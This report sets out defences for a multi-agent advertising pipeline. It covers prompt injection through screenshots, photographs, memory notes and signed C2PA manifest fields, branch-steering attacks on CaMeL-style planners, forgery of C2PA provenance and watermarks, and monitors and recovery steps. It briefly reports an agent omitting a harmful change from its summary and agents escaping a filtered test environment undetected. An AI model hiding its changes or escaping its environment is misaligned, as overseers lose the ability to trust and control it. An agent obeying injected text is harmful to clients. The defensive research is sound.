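These benchmarks test one agent at a time, but in a team, each agent's output has to reach the next as labelled data. Jing and colleagues similarly say that an agent's message should not become an unverified control signal for others. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a subagent use tools after reading outside material, as long as the labels permit each call. Under such a rule, Intake could read a supplier's file and save a draft product sheet, but could not message the Publisher. Nobody has yet measured how many tasks a six-agent media team would complete under these rules.

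### Agents that have to look at the screen

Media agents also need to see pictures, which can carry instructions. *VPI-Bench* (2025) placed visible malicious instructions on web pages and reported attack success rates of up to 51% against agents that operate a computer and up to 100% against those that operate a browser.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that work from screenshots. In the CaMeL version, the planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with branches for situations it expects, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined vision-language model describes the screen or finds a button, a separate quarantined check answers a yes/no question, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. Plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

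The protected agent retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A pipeline can achieve the higher success rate only if it can tell which attempt worked. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

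An attacker can't add new actions to the plan but can influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, the vision model classified it as one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack. A separate attack with altered pixels passed a check by a second model. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policies on values because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning. Policies should be easier to apply to a media tool such as "upload to this channel", which does have a fixed meaning.

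### When the picture has to shape the result

The Generator has to use the supplier's photograph as a reference because a short list of fields, such as "black, one lens, 12 hours", can't describe details like the shape of the grip. The pipeline can still choose its actions without using the photograph.

The Generator's planning model would receive the trusted brief, a shot list approved by a person and the name of the reference file, but not the photograph in that file. It would write a plan with 12 calls to the image model, each combining a prompt with the named file. Software would run the calls and save the results in the campaign's folder. The image model would see the photograph but have no tools, so it could not act on an instruction in the photograph to open another client's folder.

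The Reviewer must also view the keyframes, which may contain readable text from the photograph. It should run as a quarantined model and return only "accept" or a fault from a fixed list, such as "wrong colour" or "product missing", because free-text comments would bring untrusted content into the planner's context. A fixed list makes repairs less precise, since the Reviewer can't report that the strap attaches half a centimetre too low.

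The plan can also cap the cost of image generation by allowing at most three attempts per keyframe. An attacker who makes the Reviewer reject everything can then raise the number of image calls from 12 to no more than 36.

The publication policy can treat each part of the upload separately. Costa and colleagues describe such a rule for messages, where the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the text doesn't have to be. In the camera campaign, the channel, release time and link would need a label of 1. The video could keep its label of 0 if a person had accepted that exact file. The caption would pass to the upload tool as a named value, so the Publisher's planning model would never need to read it.

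Under this design, the photograph can't add a tool call, choose a different channel or change the link. These guarantees depend on correct labels and policies, and on trustworthy tools and planning models. They don't cover a 3D file that runs its own code when the renderer opens it, so the pipeline still needs a sandbox.

There is no similar guarantee for what the video shows. The image model might copy last year's lens, add a rival's logo or follow an arrow drawn on the photograph. A manipulated Reviewer might accept the result, since "accept" is always one of its permitted answers. All 12 keyframes, 12 clips and 3 cuts would still have a label of 0. From that label, the person approving them can learn that the pictures depend on outside material, but not whether they show the right camera.

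## What signed records and watermarks prove

Integrity labels work only inside the pipeline that assigns them. When a supplier sends a photograph, or an agency sends a finished cut to a broadcaster, the recipient can't see the sender's labels and needs evidence that travels with the file. A signed provenance record is stored in the file's metadata and describes its history, while a watermark is a signal embedded in the picture or sound. Both help people trace a file, but neither shows that it is safe for an agent to read.

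The best-known format for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in.

### What a manifest contains

Each C2PA record, or *manifest*, consists mainly of *assertions*, which are statements about the asset. They can give the time and place of a photograph, name the software that edited it or list the other assets used to make it. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest needs an assertion recording whether the software created the asset or opened an existing one. For newly created content, the manifest must also give a source type, such as a generative model.

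The program that writes the manifest signs it with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a company or product. If someone later changes an assertion, the signature no longer matches. A separate organisation, called a timestamp authority, can add a second signature. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) compares the authority to an independent witness who confirms having seen a particular hash at a particular time. The signed data must therefore have existed by then.

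The manifest must also be tied to one file. A *hard binding* does this with a hash of the file's bytes, so re-encoding a clip breaks the match even if the clip looks the same. A *soft binding* uses a watermark or a fingerprint (a hash of the content's general appearance or sound). It can survive compression and can be used to find a stored copy of a lost manifest, but an attacker may be able to make a different picture that matches it.

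*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software validates a manifest. The software looks for a signed manifest, checks the signature, checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and then compares the hash in the manifest with the file.

### From keyframe to clip to cut

In the camera campaign, the records could form the following chain if every tool supported C2PA.

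| Asset | Signer | Recorded origin | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's photograph | Camera or supplier's software | Captured by a camera | None |
| Keyframe | Image model's provider | Created by a generative model | Photograph |
| Clip | Video model's provider | Created by a generative model | Keyframe |
| Cut | Agency's signing service | Assembled from existing material | Clips, music |

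Fan and colleagues point out that a regenerated shot needs its own identity and its own record of how the pipeline marked it. If the Generator replaces clip 7 after a review, the old clip's manifest doesn't match the new file, and the cut has to list the new clip as an ingredient.

The signing certificates in this chain belong to companies and their products, not to any of the six agents. The agency signs the Editor's cuts with the same certificate whether or not the Editor has been hijacked. The agency could add an assertion naming the agent, but the recipient would have to trust the agency's software to name the right one.

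The agents also shouldn't hold the signing key. Young and colleagues explain that hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but it is much harder to stop an unauthorised program on the same computer from using it. A hijacked Editor that can call the signing tool can therefore misuse the key without stealing it. The signing service should be a separate program that signs a cut only if its hash matches that of the version a person accepted.

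The chain of signed records breaks wherever a tool doesn't support C2PA. If the agency saves ComfyUI keyframes as ordinary image files, the next signer can only record that it opened a picture of unknown origin. According to C2PA's security guidance, the system offers no protection against removing the whole manifest, so an attacker can also break the chain deliberately. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything.

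### A valid signature on a harmful photograph

Suppose the supplier prints an instruction in pale letters on a card, puts the card beside the product and photographs both with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature is valid, and the manifest correctly records the device, the time and the absence of editing. Intake's model can still follow the instruction on the card and open another client's folder.

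The signature shows who vouched for the assertions, and the hash shows that the bytes it covers haven't changed since. The truth of the assertions depends on the signer. C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to whether the assertions validate and rule out judging provenance data as good or bad. A completely accurate manifest can also accompany an outdated image, such as an honest supplier's photograph of last year's camera model.

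A manifest can also carry a prompt injection. For example, the signer chooses the name of the editing software, so an attacker can put an instruction in that field and sign it. If Intake passes the field to a language model, the instruction reaches the model. A validator without a language model should read the manifest and give Intake only typed results, such as "signature valid" and "source type: camera".

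### The April 2026 analysis of C2PA

The guarantees about the signer and the file also have weaknesses. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specification, several validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. Most of the team worked at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member was from the US National Security Agency. They also used formal methods, which analyse a mathematical model of a protocol, to look for attacks on version 2.2 of the specification.

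Researchers identified two security goals that C2PA claims to meet and added three that they consider essential for any such system. They concluded that C2PA versions 2.2 to 2.4 met none of the five.

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the signed record | Yes | Validators may accept a compromised key |
| Detect changes to the covered parts of the file | Yes | The same |
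| Agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Get the same verdict from every validator | No | Validators contradict each other |
| Detect changes anywhere in the file | No | The hash can skip parts of the file |

When someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but this helps only if validators check for revocation. C2PA makes the check optional for privacy reasons. Validators may check only by querying a server about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is checking. The specification forbids downloading a list of revoked certificates instead, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy better.

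Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the image, Adobe's validator marked the signature valid and another, Verifieddit, marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

A timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and get another. If the timestamping authority is honest, the new timestamp will be later than the old one, and the file will look newer than it is.

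Excluded regions let people remove private information from a file without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in such a region. Researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. A similar change could hide that an advertisement's picture came from a country where the agency has no right to use it.

The signatures still have some use despite the count of zero out of five. The excluded regions violate a goal that C2PA never claimed to meet, and the attack on the two claimed goals requires a compromised key. Someone who swaps a clip in the asset library without such a key will still cause a hash mismatch. The agency can also configure its own validator to require revocation checks and ignore metadata in excluded regions, but it can't control the tools its audience uses.

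Archived files can also fail validation because their certificates have expired. A signed image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An agency that reuses old footage should therefore save the validation result when each file arrives.

### Fixes and later attacks

The coalition does not appear to have published a reply to the study. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

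Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that the certification programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine how those products work.

Later evidence supports the sceptics. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the C2PA programme's highest current security level. Such an attack requires control of the phone, and a supplier controls its own device.

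In October 2026, Buchanan published an altered photograph that showed winning lottery numbers and carried a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp authority had worked correctly. The trick relied on regions of the file that are excluded from the hash, and version 2.4 still allows these exclusions. A studio that uses timestamps to prove when it made an image should therefore also keep an independent record of the complete file's hash.

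### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Watermarks could in principle expose a false manifest because they are part of the picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues tested conflicts between the two signals. They reported making AI images with a valid manifest describing only human editing and a watermark identifying them as AI-generated.

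Researchers generated 500 images with SDXL and added an invisible 256-bit watermark called Pixel Seal. They attached a manifest declaring the AI model to one set of copies. For another set, they used a manifest that recorded an edit by an invented program, "PhotoEditor/2.0", and gave no source type. Content Credentials Verify, a public verification site, identified the honestly labelled image as AI-generated and displayed the other as human-edited. The site didn't check the watermark, so its only warning was about the researchers' self-signed certificate.

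The researchers then wrote a joint check. It reads the manifest and counts how many of the watermark's bits it can recover:

bit accuracy = correctly recovered bits / 256

An image counts as watermarked if more than 75% of its bits are read correctly. If every bit were an independent coin toss, an unmarked image would have less than a 1 in 100 trillion chance of getting at least 192 bits right. In the experiment, the average accuracy was 0.502 for unmarked images and 0.999 for marked ones. The lowest accuracy for any marked image after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot was 0.902.

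The check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. This shows that comparing the two signals is easy when both are intact. However, the 3,500 images were seven versions of the same 500 pictures, and the test used only one strong watermark, with no attempt to remove it. The test also included no genuine photographs with valid manifests, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a supplier's real photographs.

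Nemecek and colleagues say the specification permits the misleading manifest because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose AI origins. That claim seems too broad, given the implementation guidance on source types for created content. The misleading manifest also gave a different action and a different program. More realistically, editing software might open a generated image that has no manifest. The software can truthfully record that it opened and edited the file, even though it has no information about how the image was made.

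An agency could create this contradiction by accident. If a tool strips the keyframe's manifest and the Editor exports the picture with a new one, the new manifest may describe only the edit, while the image provider's watermark can remain in the pixels. Checking the manifest and watermark together before release would catch the conflict and let the agency correct the manifest.

The absence of a watermark proves much less. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. An attacker can use a generator without adequate watermarking or try to remove the mark.

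### Combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They assumed that a secure online service had generated and signed the media, and that its databases linked the three. Only two routes gave high confidence that a file was identical to the signed original:

1. The file has a valid manifest, and the manifest's hash matches the file.
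2. The file has lost its manifest, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches.

The second route could help when a website strips metadata but leaves the part of the file covered by the hash unchanged. If the site also compresses the video, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hash won't match. The agency would know which cut the video probably came from, but not whether someone had altered a caption on the way.

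A fingerprint match never gives high confidence because different files can have similar fingerprints. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigations in which a person inspects each possible match. They also recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that investigators have access to weaker ones too.

An accurate signed record can still mislead. An attacker can use an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a genuine photograph, then cite the tool's signed record to suggest that the whole photograph is fake. Competitors could do this to a brand's real product pictures. Showing the original and the edited area would make the attack less effective.

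The 60 combinations are possible outcomes, and they aren't equally likely. Most files still have no manifest. The high-confidence result assumes a secure signing environment, but the owner of an ordinary desktop computer can alter the software that writes the manifest. An agency that wants to use the high-confidence result should therefore sign on a protected server and keep the key off artists' workstations.

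### Can an agent protect the work?

Khan and Asif (2026), in *Generative AI Agents for Controllable and Protected Content Creation*, add a Protection agent to a team of agents that plans, generates, reviews and combines images. They say this agent embeds a watermark during generation, which should make the mark more robust than one added afterwards.

Their formula describes a later step:

*I′* = *I* + *λW*

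Here *I* is the finished image, *W* is the watermark and *λ* sets its strength, typically about 0.001. The system tries to minimise a protection penalty:

penalty = ‖*I′* − *I*‖² + *αR*(*W*)

The first term measures the visible change, and *R* measures how easily software can recover the watermark after disturbances. Since *I′* − *I* equals *λW*, the penalty becomes

*λ*²‖*W*‖² + *αR*(*W*)

This penalty no longer depends on the image, so it doesn't train the Generator to produce pictures that hold the watermark better. With a positive *α*, the formula would also favour watermarks that are harder to recover, which is presumably a sign error. Other methods, such as Tree-Ring, embed their signal while the image model is still producing the picture.

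Khan and Asif didn't test their system. They planned to measure recovery after ordinary changes such as compression, noise, cropping and resizing, but left resistance to targeted removal as an open problem.

Khan, Asif and Asif (2026) mention a watermark recovery rate of 95% in *Multi-Agent Framework for Controllable and Protected Generative Content Creation*, but they didn't run an attack on their own system. Their evidence is an earlier study of a different watermark, which had a recovery rate above 90% after compression, compared with about 70% for marks added after generation. Their published procedure adds the watermark in its last step.

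Removal attacks are worth testing because they already work on other watermarks. The winning entry in a 2024 competition used a generative model to redraw marked images, which removed several kinds of watermark while keeping the pictures sharp. A media pipeline does something similar when it turns a keyframe into a clip. A mark in the keyframe may therefore disappear without an attack, so the agency should check for it in the clip and also mark the final cut.

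A watermark tied to a client account isn't enough to prove who owns an image and when they made it, though Khan and colleagues suggest it could be. Young and colleagues don't count watermarks alone as resistant to forgery, so someone else could have copied the mark onto a disputed picture. The agency would have stronger evidence if it also had a dated record of the file and the steps that produced it.

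### Marking laws in the European Union and California

The EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. Mondaq's *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect in early August 2026. Fines for violations can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A transition period may apply to older systems.

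California's AI Transparency Act imposes similar duties from August 2026, according to Young and colleagues, who wrote in January while the state was still amending the law. Providers must offer users a visible AI label, include a hidden one with the provider's name, the system's version and the creation date, and give the public a detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and keep it where technically feasible. Makers of cameras and recorders must offer users provenance data on devices they produce for sale in California from January 2028.

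California calls for labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that current technology can achieve this, since novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones.

These duties fall mainly on the company that provides the generative system. The advertising agency may become a provider if it sells its pipeline to clients as a service. The EU also has separate disclosure rules for people who publish deepfakes. The agency should make sure its editing tools don't accidentally remove a provider's marks. A mark that satisfies these laws identifies the content as AI-generated, but doesn't show that the content's claims are true or that the agents followed their instructions.

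### A private log of every version

A public manifest must be short enough for recipients to use and not reveal confidential work. The agency also needs a private log for its own investigations that records every version of every asset, including rejected ones. Each entry can contain the file's hash, its ingredients' hashes, the agent and model that made it, the prompt, any notes the agent had read, and every check or approval.

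Because the log includes the notes, it would also connect the false battery life on the product sheet to the camera-bag advertisement. A list of ingredients does not show that link.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a similar chain from source data to action, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Khan and colleagues recommend logging prompts, intermediate outputs and refinement steps to support copyright claims.

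The log can show tampering by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *H* computes a hash. If someone changes entry 12, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all the entries after it. An attacker who controls the log could recompute them, so the logging program should sign the latest hash and regularly send a copy to a system that the agents and the log's administrator can't change. Comparing the log with the last copy also shows whether someone has deleted the end of the log, but only for entries logged before that copy was made.

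The software that runs the agents' tool calls should write the entries, because an agent's own account isn't reliable. In NVIDIA's test with Codex, the agent kept a harmful change out of its summary.

*Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) explains why such records are useful for media that agents assemble from several sources. One piece can include a generated background, a graph drawn by code and a person's notes, but the image model's watermark covers only the background. The paper describes TRACE, a method for attributing an agent's work from its action log, even if someone has edited the log in certain ways. TRACE assumes that the attacker can't change the actions the agent carried out or run the job again, so the log still needs protection.

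Keeping the full history private also protects people. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights organisation, in which a documentary film-maker wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled software had asked for her name, email address and country during setup, and the footage's provenance data could expose her. The same kind of record in an advertisement could reveal a freelancer's identity or the name of an unreleased product. C2PA's *Content Credentials* encourages software makers to let creators choose whether to include certain provenance data.

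The agency can link its private log to the public manifest without publishing the log. It records the hash of each released cut and its manifest in the log, then gives an investigator or client only the relevant entries. The same records can help the agency find and replace derived assets after an attack.

### Checks on intake, promotion and release

The camera pipeline can use these signals at the points where assets enter the library, become shared references and leave for the public.

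| Point | Check | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Signature, trusted signer, revocation and hash | Treat the file as unsigned and ask the supplier |
| Intake | Regions that the hash doesn't cover | Ignore the metadata in them |
| Intake | Watermark against the declared source | Hold the file for a person |
| Promotion | Hash against the version that the Reviewer and, where required, a person accepted | Refuse promotion |
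| Promotion | Every ingredient is in the log and still approved | Refuse promotion |
| Promotion | AI-generated ingredients are still declared | Correct the record |
| Release | Final file, manifest and approval have matching hashes | Refuse the upload |
| Release | Names, prompts or unreleased material in the manifest | Remove them and sign again |
| Release | Required labels and watermark after the last export | Mark and export the cut again |

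Passing the intake checks shouldn't raise the photograph's integrity label, because the card with the hidden instruction would pass every check in the table. The supplier's signature does make it easier to find out who sent a bad file. Intake shouldn't reject every unsigned photograph, since most suppliers don't yet send signed ones. It can apply the same injection defences to signed and unsigned photographs.

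The release checks need a fixed order. Adding a watermark changes the cut's pixels and therefore its hash, so the pipeline should add it before a person accepts the file. Embedding the manifest changes the file again, but the upload tool can still compare the accepted hash with a hash of the part of the file the manifest covers. A separate check then confirms that only the manifest was added.

After the upload, the agency can download the public copy and test it. If the platform has removed the manifest or compressed the video, the original hash won't match, and the watermark may be the only link to the signed record. The agency should keep the exact file it uploaded for comparison, because a watermark can survive even if someone changes the price in the caption.

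## Monitoring, quarantine and recovery

A week after the camera campaign goes live, a customer complains that the battery lasts 12 hours, not the 20 advertised in cut 2. The agency has to find out where the 20-hour figure came from, what else contains it and whether someone planted it. The agency's private log can help only if the software recorded enough while the agents were working.

### What the log has to contain

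| Record | What it can show about the false battery life |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and job number | Which agent wrote the figure, and for which client |
| Asset versions read | Whether Intake had opened the supplier's file beforehand |
| Asset versions written | Which version of the product sheet first had the figure |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Whether the figure came from a web page, and whether Intake sent anything out |
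| Model, prompt and instruction-file versions | Whether someone changed Intake's instructions before the error |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether the Writer's notes took the figure into other campaigns |
| Approvals | Who accepted the sheet, and which version they saw |

The log needs to include all the files an agent read, even those it didn't use. If Intake opened a web page but left it out of the product sheet, a list of the sheet's sources would omit that page, even though its text could have hijacked Intake.

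A log of tool calls can miss memory reads. Some agents fetch a note with a tool call, which appears in the log. In other systems, the surrounding software adds relevant notes to the model's input automatically, so there is no tool call to log. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) compared the two arrangements using GPT-4.1. When the agent had to fetch the poisoned note, all 80 successful attacks left a visible memory read before the agent sent data out. When the software supplied the note, none of the 141 successful attacks did. Leong treats the result as tentative because the trials covered few distinct scenarios. The software should record automatic reads as separate events, which existing logging standards for agents support.

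The agency also needs to give each job a single number that stays with the work as it passes between agents. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when one agent's work triggers another's, each agent's log may contain only part of the chain of tool calls. Any shared store that agents can write to may become an unplanned channel between them, so the log should also cover temporary folders and review notes.

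### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Researchers have tested whether language models can identify the agent and step that caused a failure, a task they call *failure attribution*. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. An AI agent then searched the logs and tried to identify the same agent and step.

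| What the investigating agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs, task descriptions and system details | 54% | 17% |

An agency that saves only finished scripts, clips and messages would lose much of its ability to find the faulty step. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step, with changes, raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step to only 33%. Reruns would also cost more in a media pipeline, where each one may require new images or video.

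Newer models do better in some conditions. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on a different set of failures. The models identified the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases. They found the right step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, but in only 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. Judging by the published percentages, there were apparently just 28 long transcripts, so small differences between models mean little. The camera campaign, with 28 derived assets, is more like the long transcripts than the short ones.

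Small models' internal activations seem to contain more information about a failure than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, an open-weight model. It correctly identified the step at fault in 47.6% of the short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. This work may lead to better tools, but the classifier needs labelled failures and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't usually give.

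The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. Chen, Wang and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if its job was to catch the error and it didn't. Under that rule, the Reviewer is responsible if it had the manufacturer's record and overlooked the false battery life, even though the number entered at Intake. This definition helps the agency fix its review process but doesn't identify which files to replace.

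To trace the 20-hour figure to its source, the agency can search the stored versions of the product sheet for the first one that contains it, then look up what Intake had read before writing that version. Neither step needs a language model. If investigators use one to read the rest of the log, it should have no tools, because the log contains the same supplier text that may have hijacked Intake.

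### Warning signs in media work

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation | Effect on the finished cut's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Editor tries to change the product sheet | A hijacked Editor | Someone assigned it the wrong task | None, unless the change is visible |
| An instruction file changes | Someone planted a standing order | A planned update | Usually none |
| A workflow graph appears in a folder of photographs | Code that runs when an agent opens it | A supplier sent its project files | None |
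| Several projects suddenly reuse one reference | A poisoned picture designed to rank high in searches | A new company logo | None, unless the picture is visibly wrong |
| Generation costs rise without explanation | A Reviewer manipulated into rejecting everything, or stolen computing time | A product that is hard to draw | None, or a higher score because of the extra attempts |

A quality score might catch a swapped lens or a rival's logo, but it would miss stolen files, a new instruction that takes effect next month or a wasted rendering budget. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that alter an agent's reasoning or choice of tools but leave its final answer harmless, so checks on the output find nothing suspicious.

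The first three signals can be fixed rules. The permission table lists what the Editor may change, and only people may change instruction files, so any change without a matching approval should raise an alarm. An image folder can also have a list of permitted file types.

Reuse and cost have to be compared with normal work. A job may normally use one product photograph for all 12 keyframes, but it would be unusual for that photograph to appear in two other clients' campaigns the same afternoon. At GroundShot's average of 1.2 generation calls per shot, 12 keyframes would take about 14 calls. A job that used 36 would be worth checking, though the cause might just be a shiny product that the image model keeps getting wrong.

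### Detectors tested on agent systems

Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a monitor that receives a copy of every message between agents. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. When the language model Gemma 4 12B inspected the messages, the false-alarm rate was 11% and the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.86. These two figures imply that the monitor caught about 84% of the attacks. Fixed text rules alone had an F1 score of 0.38.

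A behavioural check found some multi-message patterns that the rules missed, but it couldn't distinguish legitimate repetition from probing. The monitor also can't stop a message before delivery. That may be acceptable for a draft script, but an alarm raised after the Publisher has uploaded a cut is too late to prevent the upload.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead check each message before the recipient acts on it. A neural network estimates how the message would change the state of each agent as its effects pass through the team. Another part of the network, which the researchers trained on normal work, tries to reconstruct those states. It does this poorly when they are unusual, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. The alarm threshold is

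threshold = median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median error comes from normal work. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far normal errors typically lie from that median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation.

In a memory-poisoning test, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the malicious messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious. Across four kinds of attack on teams of eight agents, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that SAIGuard covers only text and may miss risks in images, sound and video. In the camera pipeline, it could check the Writer's message about a photograph but not the photograph itself.

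Another approach is to set traps. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents fake tools and fake passwords that no legitimate task requires, along with lists of permitted values such as known email domains. The system raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini. It caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on that model and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. However, the paper also reports no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in 512 unprotected runs, so the two counts seem to use different definitions of success.

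The experiments used single agents, but decoys suit an asset library. The agency could add a folder that no job needs and that appears to hold files for an unreleased product. In the standard tests, the fake passwords never caught anything because the agents didn't browse files. Media agents browse files all the time, so a decoy folder might work better.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In an illustrative example, the agency's agents make 2,000 writes a day, one in 10,000 writes is malicious, and the detector wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones:

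false alarms = 2,000 × 0.07 = about 140 a day

attacks = 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days

If the detector catches every attack, only about one in 700 alarms is real, and checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly 12 hours a day. A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because this calculation already assumes that no attacks are missed. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave two false alarms a day, or ten for every attack. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

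This is why the 98.4% figure for SAIGuard doesn't apply to a pipeline where attacks are rare. If three in every eight test messages were attacks, which would fit an experiment with eight agents and three attack instances, SAIGuard's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At 2,000 writes a day, that is about 20 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

Leong measured the same effect with a detector that flags an agent for reading its memory and then sending something out. Agents in harmless sessions also do this, and the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of those sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. In another test, a check for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails, and the two checks combined still flagged 45%.

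Detectors may also raise more false alarms in media work than published rates indicate. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, with most errors on legitimate text that resembles instructions, and shot lists and briefs consist largely of instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, because results on ordinary prose don't predict them. In that study, four detectors caught more than half of the injections on two agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. Attackers who know the detector would lower the detection rates but not raise the false-alarm rates.

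The agency can also limit checks to promotions to the shared library and changes to instruction files. If these make up 40 of the 2,000 writes, a 7% false-alarm rate gives about three false alarms a day. This would miss a false note in the Writer's private memory, but such a note misleads fewer agents than one in the product sheet. For the remaining writes, the agency can rely on fixed rules and traps. Gosmar and Dahl found that raising an alarm whenever any of several detectors fired was no better than using the language model alone.

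### Recovery in order

Once an alarm proves real, the order of the repairs matters, because a compromised agent or a poisoned file can undo them.

1. **Stop publishing.** Pause the Publisher and cancel scheduled uploads. This is easy to reverse, and every hour of delay may put another faulty cut in front of the public.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Disable the suspected agent's keys and any other keys it could read. Otherwise, it could put the poisoned file back after someone removes it.
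3. **Quarantine the asset and everything derived from it.** Agents should lose access to these files, but investigators still need them. Xiong and colleagues treat suspicious notes this way in MAPLE-Guard, which keeps them in storage but makes them inactive.
4. **Clean the agents' memories.** This comes after quarantine so that agents can't pick up the false claim again from the same file, and before rebuilding so that they don't write it into the replacements.
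5. **Rebuild from trusted versions.** Use versions from before the first malicious change, which may be much older than the alarm.
6. **Correct what was released.** Replace the faulty pieces and inform the people who relied on them.

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI agents escaped a filtered test environment in 2026 and operated inside the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face for days before anyone detected them. If a studio took that long to detect an intrusion, restoring the previous night's backup could restore the attacker's files too.

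If an attack runs again every time the server starts, as in the ComfyUI campaign, restarting isn't enough. The agency should save a copy of the server as evidence and build a new one from components it has reviewed.

### Can an agent repair its own memory?

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory software and language model. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves them without the end date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. An agent could make the same kind of error with a photograph's licence if it remembered the permission but not the expiry date.

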